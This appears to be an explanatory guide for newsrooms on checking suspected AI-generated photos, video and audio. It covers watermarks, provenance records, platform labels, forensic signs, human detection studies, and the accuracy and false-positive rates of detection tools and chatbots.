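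Because of this ambiguity, The New York Times told freelance photographers in November 2026 not to use Photoshop 2027 or later updates on its assignments, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026). The newspaper's email warned that the software uses AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and that a photograph's metadata could identify it as AI-generated. Adobe says users can't turn these labels off when they use certain generative tools. An editor who finds such a label on a news photograph should therefore ask for the unedited file and compare the two before calling the picture fake.

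### The fabricated photograph of Nicolás Maduro

On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife. A picture soon spread that appeared to show two US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) agents holding Maduro beside a small aircraft. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes how fact-checkers examined it while newsrooms had no official photograph of him in custody.

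The most widely shared copy looked like a photograph of a television screen, with a news ticker along the bottom. Such copies are difficult to check, and EBU Spotlight has separately seen SynthID miss a Google-generated image in a photo of a screen. The fact-checkers found a clearer version, and SynthID detected Google's watermark in it. A newsroom that tested only the viral copy might have got no result and wrongly taken that as a sign that the image was authentic. Looking for the earliest or cleanest copy is useful even when the date of an older upload can't settle whether an image is synthetic.

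SynthID found the watermark only in small areas of the clearer version. EBU Spotlight suggested that filters had weakened the signal, since someone had added grain and a date stamp. That is plausible, but editing part of a real photograph with AI could also leave a small marked area. The watermark proved that someone had used Google's AI on the picture. To judge the scene itself, the fact-checkers compared the agency insignia and the aircraft with verified reports of the operation. The photograph Trump later posted showed Maduro in different clothes.

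The evidence was stronger for a set of higher-resolution pictures on Instagram. SynthID detected watermarks across large areas of every picture, with very high confidence, and the uploader's profile described him as a "Professional in artificial intelligence". This evidence showed that the pictures were fabricated, although the capture they depicted had happened. SynthID would have found nothing if their maker had used a generator that doesn't add watermarks.

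Annie Lab's fact-checkers used both a watermark and source tracing to check a 16-second video about the war in Iran. The clip supposedly showed Iranian forces holding captured Israeli soldiers, or American ones in some posts. Annie Lab's *False* reports that SynthID detected Google's watermark. The fact-checkers also followed a name visible on the clip to a Facebook account that had posted it with an AI label a day before the viral post. The creator didn't reply to their questions, but his label supported the watermark result, and his page contained other apparently synthetic videos of the conflict.

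### Carrying a record through a newsroom

Newsrooms can also sign their own work so that others can check where it came from. The ideal, which C2PA's supporters call "glass-to-glass", is an unbroken record from the camera's lens to the reader's screen. Schellmann and colleagues describe one unnamed news organisation's progress towards this.

The organisation relies on outside companies' software to bring in, edit, archive and publish pictures, and each program has to preserve the manifest. The program that brings pictures in stripped it out until staff persuaded the vendor to fix the problem. The archive vendor then moved to a cloud-based product, which tests showed was preserving manifests, although staff had at first thought it was removing them. The organisation can now keep manifests intact for internal use. Its content management system, which publishes pages to the website, still doesn't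 support C2PA, so the manifest is lost just before publication.

Picture editors at the organisation can inspect a photograph's history, but readers can't. The organisation could put an icon beside the picture, but readers would have to trust its explanation of what the icon means. Schellmann and colleagues suspect that a well-known national outlet might weaken its reputation by adding another credential. They also think a local outlet that runs national or international news might gain trust if its audience understood the standard. They don't present audience data for either prediction.

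Publishing the full record may also be dangerous. It could reveal where a reporter met an anonymous source, and an authoritarian government could use the camera data to track journalists. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a WITNESS scenario in which a documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. C2PA's core standard doesn't require a creator's identity, and it allows people to redact information. But a source may not know what her software has recorded, so the newsroom should inspect a file before passing it on or publishing it.

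For these reasons, a news organisation may deliberately send photographers into hostile places with cameras that don't sign. Many freelancers and witnesses don't have signing cameras. Readers might trust unsigned pictures less because they would appear as unverified beside signed ones. An outlet that insisted on signed files would also lose much of the footage it most needs from wars and protests.

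### What platforms keep and display

Most suspect recordings reach journalists through social media, where provenance records often disappear. The AI Incident Database describes a Washington Post test in which reporters uploaded a marked AI video to eight major platforms. All eight removed the marker. Only YouTube told viewers the video was synthetic, and it put the notice in the description, where they had to look for it.

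A platform can also read a record on upload and show a label without keeping the record for others to inspect. For Indicator's March 2026 audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what he posted there, the highest rate. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025. Because these tests used AI material, they don't show how often platforms preserve the record of a genuine, signed photograph.

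Part of the problem is that companies write and read the information differently. Meta's generator used an older metadata field from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news media, while OpenAI and Google used C2PA. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, Instagram appeared to read the older field but not C2PA, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but missed the more complex version of C2PA that Google used. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, also expressed concern about reports that Meta labels only some of the output of its own AI tools.

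For now, a journalist can infer very little from the absence of a label on a post, and she still has to ask the uploader for the original file. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible and let users inspect it. Young and colleagues warn that the law's wording may also cover unsigned metadata, in which case platforms could display information that anyone could have edited.

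## Looking and listening for signs of generation

If a file has no readable watermark or provenance record, an examiner can still study its picture and sound. The most informative signs are those a camera or microphone could not have recorded, such as a shadow pointing towards the sun. Surface flaws, such as a badly drawn hand, are weaker evidence because they are weaknesses of particular generators that newer versions often fix.

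According to GIJN's *AI Detection Reporting Guide*, faults such as extra fingers, misspelled protest signs, misaligned ears and painted-on teeth used to give synthetic images away but have become rare. The guide describes an experienced fact-checker who declared a synthetic image authentic because the hand had five fingers. Looking for extra fingers can also produce false positives, as when people claimed to see six fingers in a video of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

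### Geometry and movement

A camera projects a three-dimensional scene onto a flat picture, so genuine photographs follow geometric rules. Lines that are parallel in the scene, such as the rails of a straight railway track, run towards a single vanishing point. An examiner can extend a building's roofline and the rows of windows below it to see whether they meet at one point.

To test shadows, an analyst draws a line from the tip of a lamp post's shadow through the top of the post, then does the same for a person and a car. If the sun is the only light source, the extended lines must all meet at one point, or run parallel if the sun is directly to one side. Lines joining objects to their reflections in a flat mirror or still water follow the same rule.

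GIJN also offers quicker versions for reporters on deadline, but some would wrongly flag genuine photographs. Its rules treat more than one vanishing point on a building as an AI error and require all shadows to point in the same direction. A normal photograph of a building's corner has a separate vanishing point for each wall. Parallel shadows on the ground also appear to spread apart or converge, as rails do. Wide-angle lenses bend straight lines, and sloping ground changes a shadow's direction. The full tests are sound only when the examiner knows which lines are parallel in the real scene.

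Generators can break these rules because they learn from examples what scenes look like and usually don't calculate how light travels through them. GIJN illustrates the problem with an image from DALL-E 2, an old OpenAI generator, so the example is weak evidence of how often the newest ones fail. A picture that passes every geometric test may still be synthetic.

Newer video generators still make mistakes with movement. For *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people a mix of real clips and clips from Google's Veo 3.1, playing each clip twice. In one synthetic clip, juice poured from a dispenser but the liquid level didn't change. Viewers mostly watched the stream the first time and paid more attention to the level the second time. An examiner can deliberately follow a different object on each viewing, then step through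 the frames to see whether a hand merges with the cup it is holding, or a pedestrian walks behind a post and never comes out.

A newsroom can compare a video with pictures of the real object without knowing what errors a particular generator tends to make. PolitiFact checked a video that supposedly showed the USS Abraham Lincoln sinking and found that the lines on the deck didn't match those in Associated Press photographs of the carrier.

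When a video shows someone speaking, the examiner slows it down and checks whether the mouth movements match the sound. Lips have to close for *p*, *b* and *m*. If the sound is late by the same amount throughout, the cause is probably a technical fault. If the lips match some words but not others, someone may have altered the mouth or replaced the soundtrack, though ordinary dubbing looks the same.

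### Breath, echo and background noise

With the candidate's forty seconds of audio, an examiner would listen for breaths before long phrases and for background sounds that continue under the words. She would also listen to the echo, because sounds die away differently in each room and a change mid-sentence suggests that someone joined two recordings. A join may also interrupt a steady hum or cut off the end of a word. These breaks are often easier to see on a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is from moment to moment.

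In October 2023, Israel's government released a recording that it said was of Hamas members discussing the Al-Ahli hospital explosion. According to GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, Arab journalists doubted the dialect, syntax and accents, and Channel 4 News judged it likely to be fake dialogue stitched together from two recordings. Splicing like this doesn't require AI, and a forger could use it to rearrange a candidate's recorded words into a confession in her own voice.

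Breathing and hesitation have become less useful for telling whether speech is generated. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners judged 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls largely by pauses, hesitations and emotional tone, which speech generators can increasingly imitate. Their average accuracy was worse than guessing.

Language can still expose a crude fake. The Ukrainian fact-checking group StopFake played a supposed recording of President Biden to several native speakers of American English, who immediately noticed that the voice mispronounced "patriot". But people who know a speaker are less reliable than one might expect. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants heard a clone of the voice of a professor they knew and correctly recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time. A former colleague's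 confirmation that a recording sounds like a candidate is therefore rather weak evidence that it is real.

### The same flaws in genuine recordings

Ordinary cameras, editing and software produce many of the flaws that people now associate with AI. Social media platforms compress video by storing some frames in full and only the changes for the frames in between. At low quality, compression discards small changes, so a distant face may smear or freeze and then suddenly sharpen.

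Motion blur can make objects merge. In dim light, a phone may expose each frame for a thirtieth of a second. A hand moving at three metres a second travels ten centimetres in that time, and its fingers can run together or disappear into the background. A jump cut can make a cup vanish from a table. Beauty filters smooth skin, and video-call software that replaces the background may also remove part of an ear or a raised hand.

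Real audio recordings can also show supposed signs of AI. Noise suppression on a phone can remove breaths and background sound, leaving the unnatural silence that PolitiFact and GIJN list as a sign of AI. GIJN's audio guide warns that a voice may sound unnatural because the speaker is reading a script under extreme pressure, as hostages sometimes do. General advice to look for glitches is therefore risky, because shaky, compressed clips from witnesses to violence are among the footage most likely to contain them.

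Some other signs are just as ambiguous. GIJN suggests being immediately suspicious if a protest leader has flawless make-up, but a real leader may have expected cameras. PolitiFact notes that some generators can't make clips longer than eight seconds, so a video made up of short clips might be synthetic. However, much edited news footage also consists of shots that short.

A newsroom can test an innocent explanation for a flaw by sending its own clip through the same app. If the same flaw appears, it is weak evidence of AI, but even if it doesn't, the examiner still needs the original file to rule out other causes. Staff who look at fakes all day may also need to guard against being too suspicious. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), an experiment with 100 people, found that watching realistic AI videos reduced confidence in the authentic videos that followed.

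### How often people judge correctly

Early experiments were fairly encouraging. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants. In one, 302 people watched videos with sound of two very familiar politicians, Donald Trump and Joe Biden. They correctly identified 86% of real presidential speeches, 83% of deepfakes voiced by an actor, and 72% of deepfakes with computer-generated voices.

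More recent video experiments have mostly used silent clips of unfamiliar people or scenes. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested American adults in November 2025 with clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) recruited people with no professional experience of AI or video production. Runway, which sells a video generator, tested its own Gen-4.5 model. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) used mainly videos in which software had altered or swapped a face. Guessing would have been about 50% accurate in every experiment in this table.

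| Study | Participants | Material | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | Health, environmental and entertainment scenes | 62.5% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | Film, historical and nature scenes | 60% |
| Runway | 1,043 | Five-second clips | 57.1% |
| Shi and colleagues | 40 | Physical events, each watched twice | 78.4% |
| Postiglione and colleagues | 100 for each of two sets | Altered faces in YouTube videos; face swaps in home videos | 74.3% and 78.4% |

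Accuracy varied widely between types of clip. Sarfraz and colleagues' participants recognised as synthetic 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those it had generated from text. They recognised only about 48% of the genuine nature footage as real. Overall, participants called slightly under half of the clips synthetic (about 57% of the synthetic ones and 36% of the real ones), which doesn't support the researchers' claim of a general bias towards calling clips synthetic.

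The most relevant results for political video come from *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), which tested people on silent clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The synthetic clips came from seven recent generators. People caught 52.6% of the synthetic clips and recognised 76.0% of the real ones, wrongly calling the other 24% fake. They had some ability to tell the two apart, since someone who was only guessing would call real and synthetic clips fake equally often. But they still accepted nearly half the fakes, and *DF26* describes the 52.6% as near chance. On two collections consisting largely of face swaps and talking-face fakes, people caught 74.5% and 69.8%, which suggests that fully generated speakers are harder to spot.

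Confidence is a poor guide to who is right. In Xue and colleagues' study, the least accurate quarter of participants judged 45% of clips correctly and the most accurate quarter judged 82% correctly, but their average certainty was 62% and 67%. Sorting people by their scores on just 18 clips exaggerates the accuracy gap, since some of the lowest scorers were unlucky. Even so, an editor shouldn't defer to whichever colleague sounds most sure.

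Asking several people to judge a video separately may help more. When Postiglione and colleagues combined their participants' ratings, about six per video, accuracy rose to 89% on the YouTube set and 93% on the home videos. They gave more weight to ratings from people who had done well on other videos, which a newsroom could do only if it recorded past judgements. Even with combined ratings, a newsroom would miss a fake that fools nearly everyone.

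Results for voices are similarly mixed. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy* reviews voice-clone studies, many of which found accuracy between 60% and 80%. Native speakers had an advantage and training could help. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes experiments by Barrington and colleagues in which people judged a clone to be the same person as the real speaker about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time.

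In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), a study that 152 people attempted, the majority of listeners mistook all five fully synthetic recordings for partly synthetic ones. They noticed manipulation but underestimated its extent. Their judgment would still have been a useful warning for an editor deciding whether to trust a clip.

Most of these participants were members of the public who had only the clip to judge. A trained examiner with the original file and several hours might do considerably better, but experience does not guarantee accuracy. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who specialises in media forensics, no longer trusts his own eyes, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

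### Genuine pictures sharpened with AI

A recording of a real event can also contain synthetic detail. Suppose a witness films a shooting from across the street, and the officer's face occupies 20 by 20 pixels. Ordinary enlargement to 80 by 80 blends neighbouring pixels and leaves the face blurred. An AI model asked to do the same adds eyes, skin and hair that resemble those in its training pictures. Many different faces would produce the same blurred patch, so the face in the enlarged picture may not look like the officer's.

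An AI-sharpened copy can look like better evidence than the original but be less reliable for establishing who was there. When The Minnesota Star Tribune's journalists tried to track the officer who shot Renee Good by his haircut, they needed to know that the camera had recorded that haircut. In a sharpened copy, the software might have created the hairline. A badge number or an object in someone's hand would be just as doubtful.

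Software that adds frames to make video smoother creates a similar problem with movement. In 2003, the nanny Claudia Muro was jailed after a security camera's low frame rate made her gentle movements look violent. She spent 29 months in jail, according to GIJN. AI could now fill the gaps between such frames with smooth motion, but that motion would be only an estimate, and viewers might mistake it for a record of what she did.

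People find such partial changes hard to see. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged 75.3% of clips correctly overall but had more trouble with clips in which software had filled in part of the picture or added frames. In a study by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants caught only 49% of clips in which AI had extended genuine footage beyond the edges of the frame, and 32% when the footage was historical.

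Software can also turn a real photograph into a video of an invented event. GIJN describes a video of a supposed Israeli strike on Iran's Evin Prison that someone had generated from a 2023 photograph. The video showed a real place, but its shrubs were leafless, and the strike had supposedly happened in summer.

A newsroom should keep the earliest unsharpened copy and use it for any identification. Brightening the whole frame is safer than AI sharpening because it doesn't invent features, though it can exaggerate noise. If an AI-sharpened version is already circulating, reporters need to explain that the added detail is unreliable without implying that the event was made up.

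Even the file from the phone may not show what the lens captured, since some cameras now use generative AI. Masud and colleagues address this problem in a paper for the workshop *Authenticity & Provenance in the age of Generative AI* (2026). When a story depends on a small detail in such a file, a second recording from a different device is a useful check.

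## How detection software works and how often it errs

Detection software searches a file for patterns that generators leave behind, including many that people can't see or hear. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Showing Donald Trump Walking With JFK Jr. Is AI-Generated* (2026) describes a typical use, checking a TikTok post that appeared to show Trump with John F. Kennedy Jr., who died in 1999. Two online tools rated the picture at least 99% likely to contain AI-generated content. The fact-checkers also found the original photograph from June 2025, which showed only Trump, so they hardly needed the scores. An editor who can't find an original relies more on the scores and needs to know how often such tools are wrong.

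### How a detector learns

To build a detector, developers collect many files and label each one genuine or synthetic. They feed the files to a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. For each file, the network produces a score, usually between 0 for genuine and 1 for synthetic. The training software compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the numbers slightly so that synthetic files would score higher next time and genuine ones lower. After many repetitions, the network gives high scores to new files that share patterns with the synthetic examples.

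Developers don't specify which patterns the network uses. Some patterns come from the generator. For example, enlarging a small internal version of a picture to full size can leave faint regularities in the pixels. Others are accidental features of the training collection. If most of the genuine pictures are compressed and the synthetic ones aren't, a network can do well in training just by measuring compression. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports that researchers found such shortcuts in GenImage, a popular collection of more than a million pictures.

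Miyachi and Uys, who work for BitMind, explain how the detector it sells scores a picture. The software resizes or crops the picture to 384 by 384 pixels, passes it to four networks with different designs, and combines their outputs into one score. Each network failed badly on some kind of fake when used alone. One did much worse than guessing on an older set of face swaps that two of the others handled well. Resizing might also erase a forger's changes to small details. In a press photograph 4,000 pixels wide, a badge 100 pixels across would shrink to about ten.

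### Scores and thresholds

Most tools turn the score into a label by comparing it with a threshold, commonly 0.5. Some show the user both the score and the label, while others show only the label. The probability that the file is synthetic also depends on what else the newsroom knows, so it is not the same as the score.

Researchers often measure detectors by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. AUC doesn't take into account the threshold, the score above which a tool labels a file fake, so a detector can have a high AUC and still give bad verdicts. Suppose three genuine pictures score 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, and three fakes score 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45. Every fake scores higher than every genuine picture, so the AUC is 100%. But a tool with a threshold of 0.5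 would pass all three fakes as genuine.

Something close to this happened when Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, ran 36 systems on 100 pictures that they had chosen to be difficult. The set included face swaps, stills from AI video and photographs that someone had edited with a phone's AI features. The five commercial tools produced these results at a threshold of 0.5:

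| Tool | AUC | Fakes caught | Genuine pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 98% | 99% | 3 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 89% | 84% | 2 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 92% | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 90% | 30% | 0 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 70% | 25% | 0 of 21 |

Hive and Reality Defender had almost the same AUC, but Reality Defender caught 66 of the 79 fakes and Hive only 24. Hive usually scored fakes higher than genuine pictures, but many of those scores were below the 0.5 threshold. A user could lower the threshold to catch more fakes, but would risk flagging more genuine pictures. Choosing a sensible threshold would require many files of known origin.

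Overall accuracy can hide a high false-positive rate. One open-source detector classified about 81% of the pictures correctly, the third-best of the 36 results. It caught every fake but also flagged 19 of the 21 genuine pictures. Calling every picture fake would have been right 79% of the time. Editors comparing tools should therefore ask for both the false-positive and false-negative rates.

Deshmukh and colleagues ran each system only once, and 78 of the pictures were no more than 256 pixels on their longer side. Their results are better evidence of where the systems fail than of how often they would fail on what a picture desk normally receives.

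### Why detectors do worse on circulating files

Academic detectors often score almost perfectly on the collections their developers used. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on files that social media users and users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, had flagged in 2024 as possibly AI-made. The collection contained 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. The AUC of open-source detectors fell by an average of 48% for audio and 45% for images, which left them close to guessing. The researchers report a 50% fall for video, although their results for the three video detectors imply about 41%.

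In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes, most of them American, and found a similar weakness. No detector from a university or a US defence research programme had an AUC above 75%. One detector from the defence programme classified more than 99% of the fake images as genuine.

Its developers designed that detector for pictures from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator. Many newer generators leave different traces because they use diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps. Researchers at WITNESS describe the same problem in the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*. In their February 2024 tests, a tool for spotting GAN profile pictures labelled a face from the diffusion generator Midjourney as probably a real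 person.

Retraining detectors on newer fakes improves their results. BitMind tested successive versions of its detector on pictures from recent generators. The November 2025 version, which had not trained on those generators, had an AUC of 84%. The April 2026 version, which had trained on other pictures from them, reached 90%. On video, the AUC rose from 86% to 94%. In CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025), the computer scientist Siwei Lyu also says that detectors go out of date when they have not trained on newer fakes, and adds that people who intend to deceive become good at hiding their traces.

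Compression and resizing can destroy the fine detail that a detector relies on. In a test of face-swapped pictures, the AUC of BitMind's detector fell from 94% on the originals to 86% on compressed copies and 80% on copies shrunk to 128 pixels. The AUC of an older open-source detector fell from 86% to 36% on the shrunken copies. WITNESS saw a similar effect with a 2024 robocall that used a synthetic version of President Biden's voice. One tool rated a downloaded copy 74% likely to be fake, but rated a re-recording very likely real. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra compression, blurring or rotation made little difference to most detectors. They suggest that social media platforms had already degraded the files. If so, a newsroom would gain most from finding a copy that has never been through a platform.

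Audio detectors also have trouble with material unlike their training examples. Chandra and colleagues retrained three audio detectors on part of their collection and examined the remaining errors. Accuracy was about 7% lower for speech in languages other than English and 18% lower for clips with background music. Music also made the detectors much more likely to miss a fake, so adding a song could help a forger avoid detection.

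Detectors can also miss partly altered files because most give one score to the whole file, and a small synthetic area may not raise it enough. When BitMind tested its detector on pictures in which AI had filled in one region, the AUC stayed at about 98% or more for four such generators, which means the detector nearly always scored the altered pictures above genuine ones. But it caught only 41% to 53% of them at the default threshold, because the rest still scored below 0.5. WITNESS used AI to replace a car with a tank in a real photograph of Ukrainian refugees, and a detection tool rated the result as unlikely to be AI-generated. Chandra and colleagues found that the accuracy of video detectors fell by 31% when only some of the faces in a video were fake.

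Detectors have improved since 2024, at least on fakes from that year. In the Deepfake-Eval-2024 tests, the best commercial image detector was right 82% of the time, and the best open-source one 69%, even after retraining. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports 81% for a freely available model trained more carefully. Its training data came from part of the same collection, so it included fakes much like those in the test. BitMind's April 2026 version had an AUC of 92% on the collection's images and 82% on its videos, slightly above the best commercial results from December 2024. By then, BitMind's developers had also had more than a year to gather examples from the generators of 2024.

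Testing a detector on material made after its developers finished training it gives a better indication of how it handles new fakes. BitMind's April version caught 92% of about 16,000 synthetic images and 80% of about 17,000 synthetic videos that participants in a BitMind-linked competition produced more than two months later. The test included no genuine files, so it could not measure the false-positive rate.

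### Genuine and edited news photographs

*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports the most relevant test of false positives for a newsroom. In late April and early May 2026, the three researchers, who worked for the news-reliability rating company NewsGuard, ran 45 images through the free or cheapest version of five detection tools. Fifteen were genuine images of the Iran war from news organisations and Google Earth. The other 30 were a light and a heavy edit of each, made with ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred unnecessary parts of the background, while the heavy edit changed the image's meaning, for example by adding a missile strike on a ship or changing the flags. The researchers counted a score of 50% or more as a verdict of AI-generated.

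| Tool | Genuine images flagged (of 15) | Light edits flagged (of 15) | Heavy edits flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The tools were wrong in 10 of their 75 verdicts on genuine images, or 13%. Hive and Sightengine, the two that cleared every genuine image, did worst on the heavy edits. NewsGuard's article gives Hive's result on those edits as both nine of 15, which is 60%, and 73.33%, which would be 11 of 15. Hive ranks fourth on heavy edits with either figure.

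Fifteen images are too few to show that a tool rarely flags genuine photographs. A tool that wrongly flags one in ten would still clear 15 in a row about a fifth of the time. The audit also included no fully AI-generated images, which several of these tools are mainly designed to detect. Sightengine's founder told NewsGuard that its basic model is meant for fully generated or heavily edited images, and that the company has more advanced models for lighter edits.

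It is debatable whether flagging the light edits was a mistake. AI had altered those files, and an image generator may redraw much of a picture even when someone asks only for better lighting. ScamAI's co-founder said its model is designed to classify a real image with an AI filter as manipulated. That might help an editor who wants to know whether software has altered the picture, but it would mislead her if she wanted to know whether the missile in it was really there. A light edit of this kind apparently led Hive to flag a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu during the war.

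The tools gave conflicting results for 35 of the 45 images. When NewsGuard used AI to write the slogan "No Kings" on a missile in a photograph, three tools flagged the picture and two did not. A second tool may therefore test for something slightly different from the first. If the results conflict, an editor can't rely on the majority result without knowing what each tool tests for.

The companies' explanations for the false positives are worrying for anyone who covers conflict. ScamAI's co-founder said that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image. ZeroGPT's chief executive blamed resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur. He added, "News images from conflict zones can often contain several of these qualities".

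The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* describes a broader but less detailed test that reporters ran in February 2026. They made more than 1,000 scans with more than a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many of the tools recognised a simple AI picture of two people laughing, but they had more trouble with a synthetic picture of a seaside port. The newspaper suggests that some developers train detectors mainly on faces because their customers want to prevent identity fraud. The White House had posted an altered picture of a woman arrested in Minneapolis, and most of the tools judged it to be real. They also missed most of the AI edits that the reporters made to real photographs.

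Overall, The New York Times found the tools better at recognising real images than fake ones. NewsGuard's results were similar. The five tools it tested passed 20 of the 75 heavy edits as real (counting Hive as having caught nine), twice as many errors as they made on genuine images. A "real" verdict is therefore weak evidence that an image is genuine, particularly if someone may have altered only part of it.

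Watermark readers can also produce apparent false positives. Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's SynthID detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the tool.

### Video and sound

Fewer tools can check video than images, and they generally do worse on video. Lin and colleagues tested nine commercial tools on images in September 2025 but only three on video. AI or Not's AUC was 95% for images and 59% for video. Hive's was 94% for images and 78% for video, and at the standard threshold it missed 66% of the fake videos. The 66% must count missed fakes because a model that called every file fake scored 0% on the same measure, though the paper's text describes the figure as a tendency to flag real videos.

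The published results imply that AI or Not missed 17% of the fake videos but wrongly flagged more than half of the roughly 32 genuine ones. None of the three tools was right more often than someone would have been by calling every video fake.

Detectors can miss alterations because they examine only a small part of a video. BitMind's software samples about 16 frames. If those frames were spread evenly over a forty-second clip, they would be two and a half seconds apart, and the software could miss an alteration lasting one second. On the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos, the software caught 224 of 385 fakes at its default threshold and wrongly flagged 59 of 429 genuine clips. A newsroom that suspects a particular moment would do better to test both the whole clip and that moment alone, cut from the best available copy.

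The best commercial audio detector that Chandra and colleagues tested was right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for images and 78% for video, but the way the researchers labelled recordings favours the audio tools. When they couldn't trace a recording to a source, they labelled it fake only if they could hear signs of generation and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. Fakes that the detectors missed were therefore less likely to be labelled as fake.

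The New York Times' tests don't have that problem, because the reporters knew which files were synthetic. Of the seven tools that could check audio, the two best, from Sensity and Resemble.ai, recognised synthetic voices and music even after heavy alteration, and recognised the real voices too. The article doesn't give the number of clips used.

A dedicated audio detector is more likely than a general one to help the editor with forty seconds of a candidate's voice, provided she has a clean copy. If the clip has music under it, or someone recorded it from a loudspeaker, a result of "real" would be much weaker evidence that it is authentic. She could test the tool on authentic speeches by the candidate, re-recorded in the same way, to see whether it flags them as fake.

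### Asking a chatbot

People also upload suspect pictures to general chatbots to ask whether the pictures are real. A specialist detector learns from labelled fakes and returns a score, while a chatbot learns from a huge range of text and images, serves many purposes, and may search the web before answering. It can point to an odd hand or an older news story, which a journalist can then check, but it may reach its verdict by recognising a famous picture rather than by finding signs that the picture was generated.

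That may explain why two tests of chatbots produced such different results. Lin and colleagues asked ten image-reading models for only a number from 0 to 100. GPT-5 had an AUC of 97% on political images, as good as the best specialist tool, and 85% on videos, better than all three specialist tools. It still missed 18% of the fake images and 37% of the fake videos at the standard threshold. Most of these fakes had already circulated widely, and fact-checkers had written about some of them, so they could have been in the model's training data, or the model could have found them online.

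Deshmukh and colleagues used less familiar pictures, with file names that gave no clue to whether they were fake. OpenAI's GPT had an AUC of 62% and caught 23% of the fakes. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 35% and flagged no genuine pictures as fake, while Gemini caught 52% and flagged one. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, flagged all 21 genuine pictures. The two tests used different prompts and model versions, so recognition is only one possible reason for the gap. But the second test is closer to what an editor faces with a clip that nobody has checked.

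In The New York Times' test, ChatGPT failed to recognise a synthetic picture it had made moments earlier. The test took place before OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to its images. When Gemini labels a picture synthetic, a journalist should check whether the label is based on a detected watermark or only on how the picture looks.

Chatbots are also unreliable for finding existing fact checks. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that several had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims, both before and after it published articles on that content and those claims.

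### Why vendors' accuracy claims look better

ScamAI advertises 95.3% detection accuracy on its website, but its tool flagged six of NewsGuard's 15 genuine images. Lin and colleagues report that several companies claim more than 98% or 99% accuracy, but four of the nine image tools they tested were right less than 65% of the time. The companies' claims may be honest, since they usually come from tests with cleaner files, more familiar generators or a different definition of a fake.

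The same version of BitMind's detector performed very differently depending on the test. Miyachi and Uys set the threshold so that the software would wrongly flag 1% of the genuine files in each collection. It then caught 99.9% of the fakes in GenImage, but only 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024. A newsroom that bought the software to check circulating video would get a detection rate closer to 24%, even though a company could truthfully advertise 99.9%.

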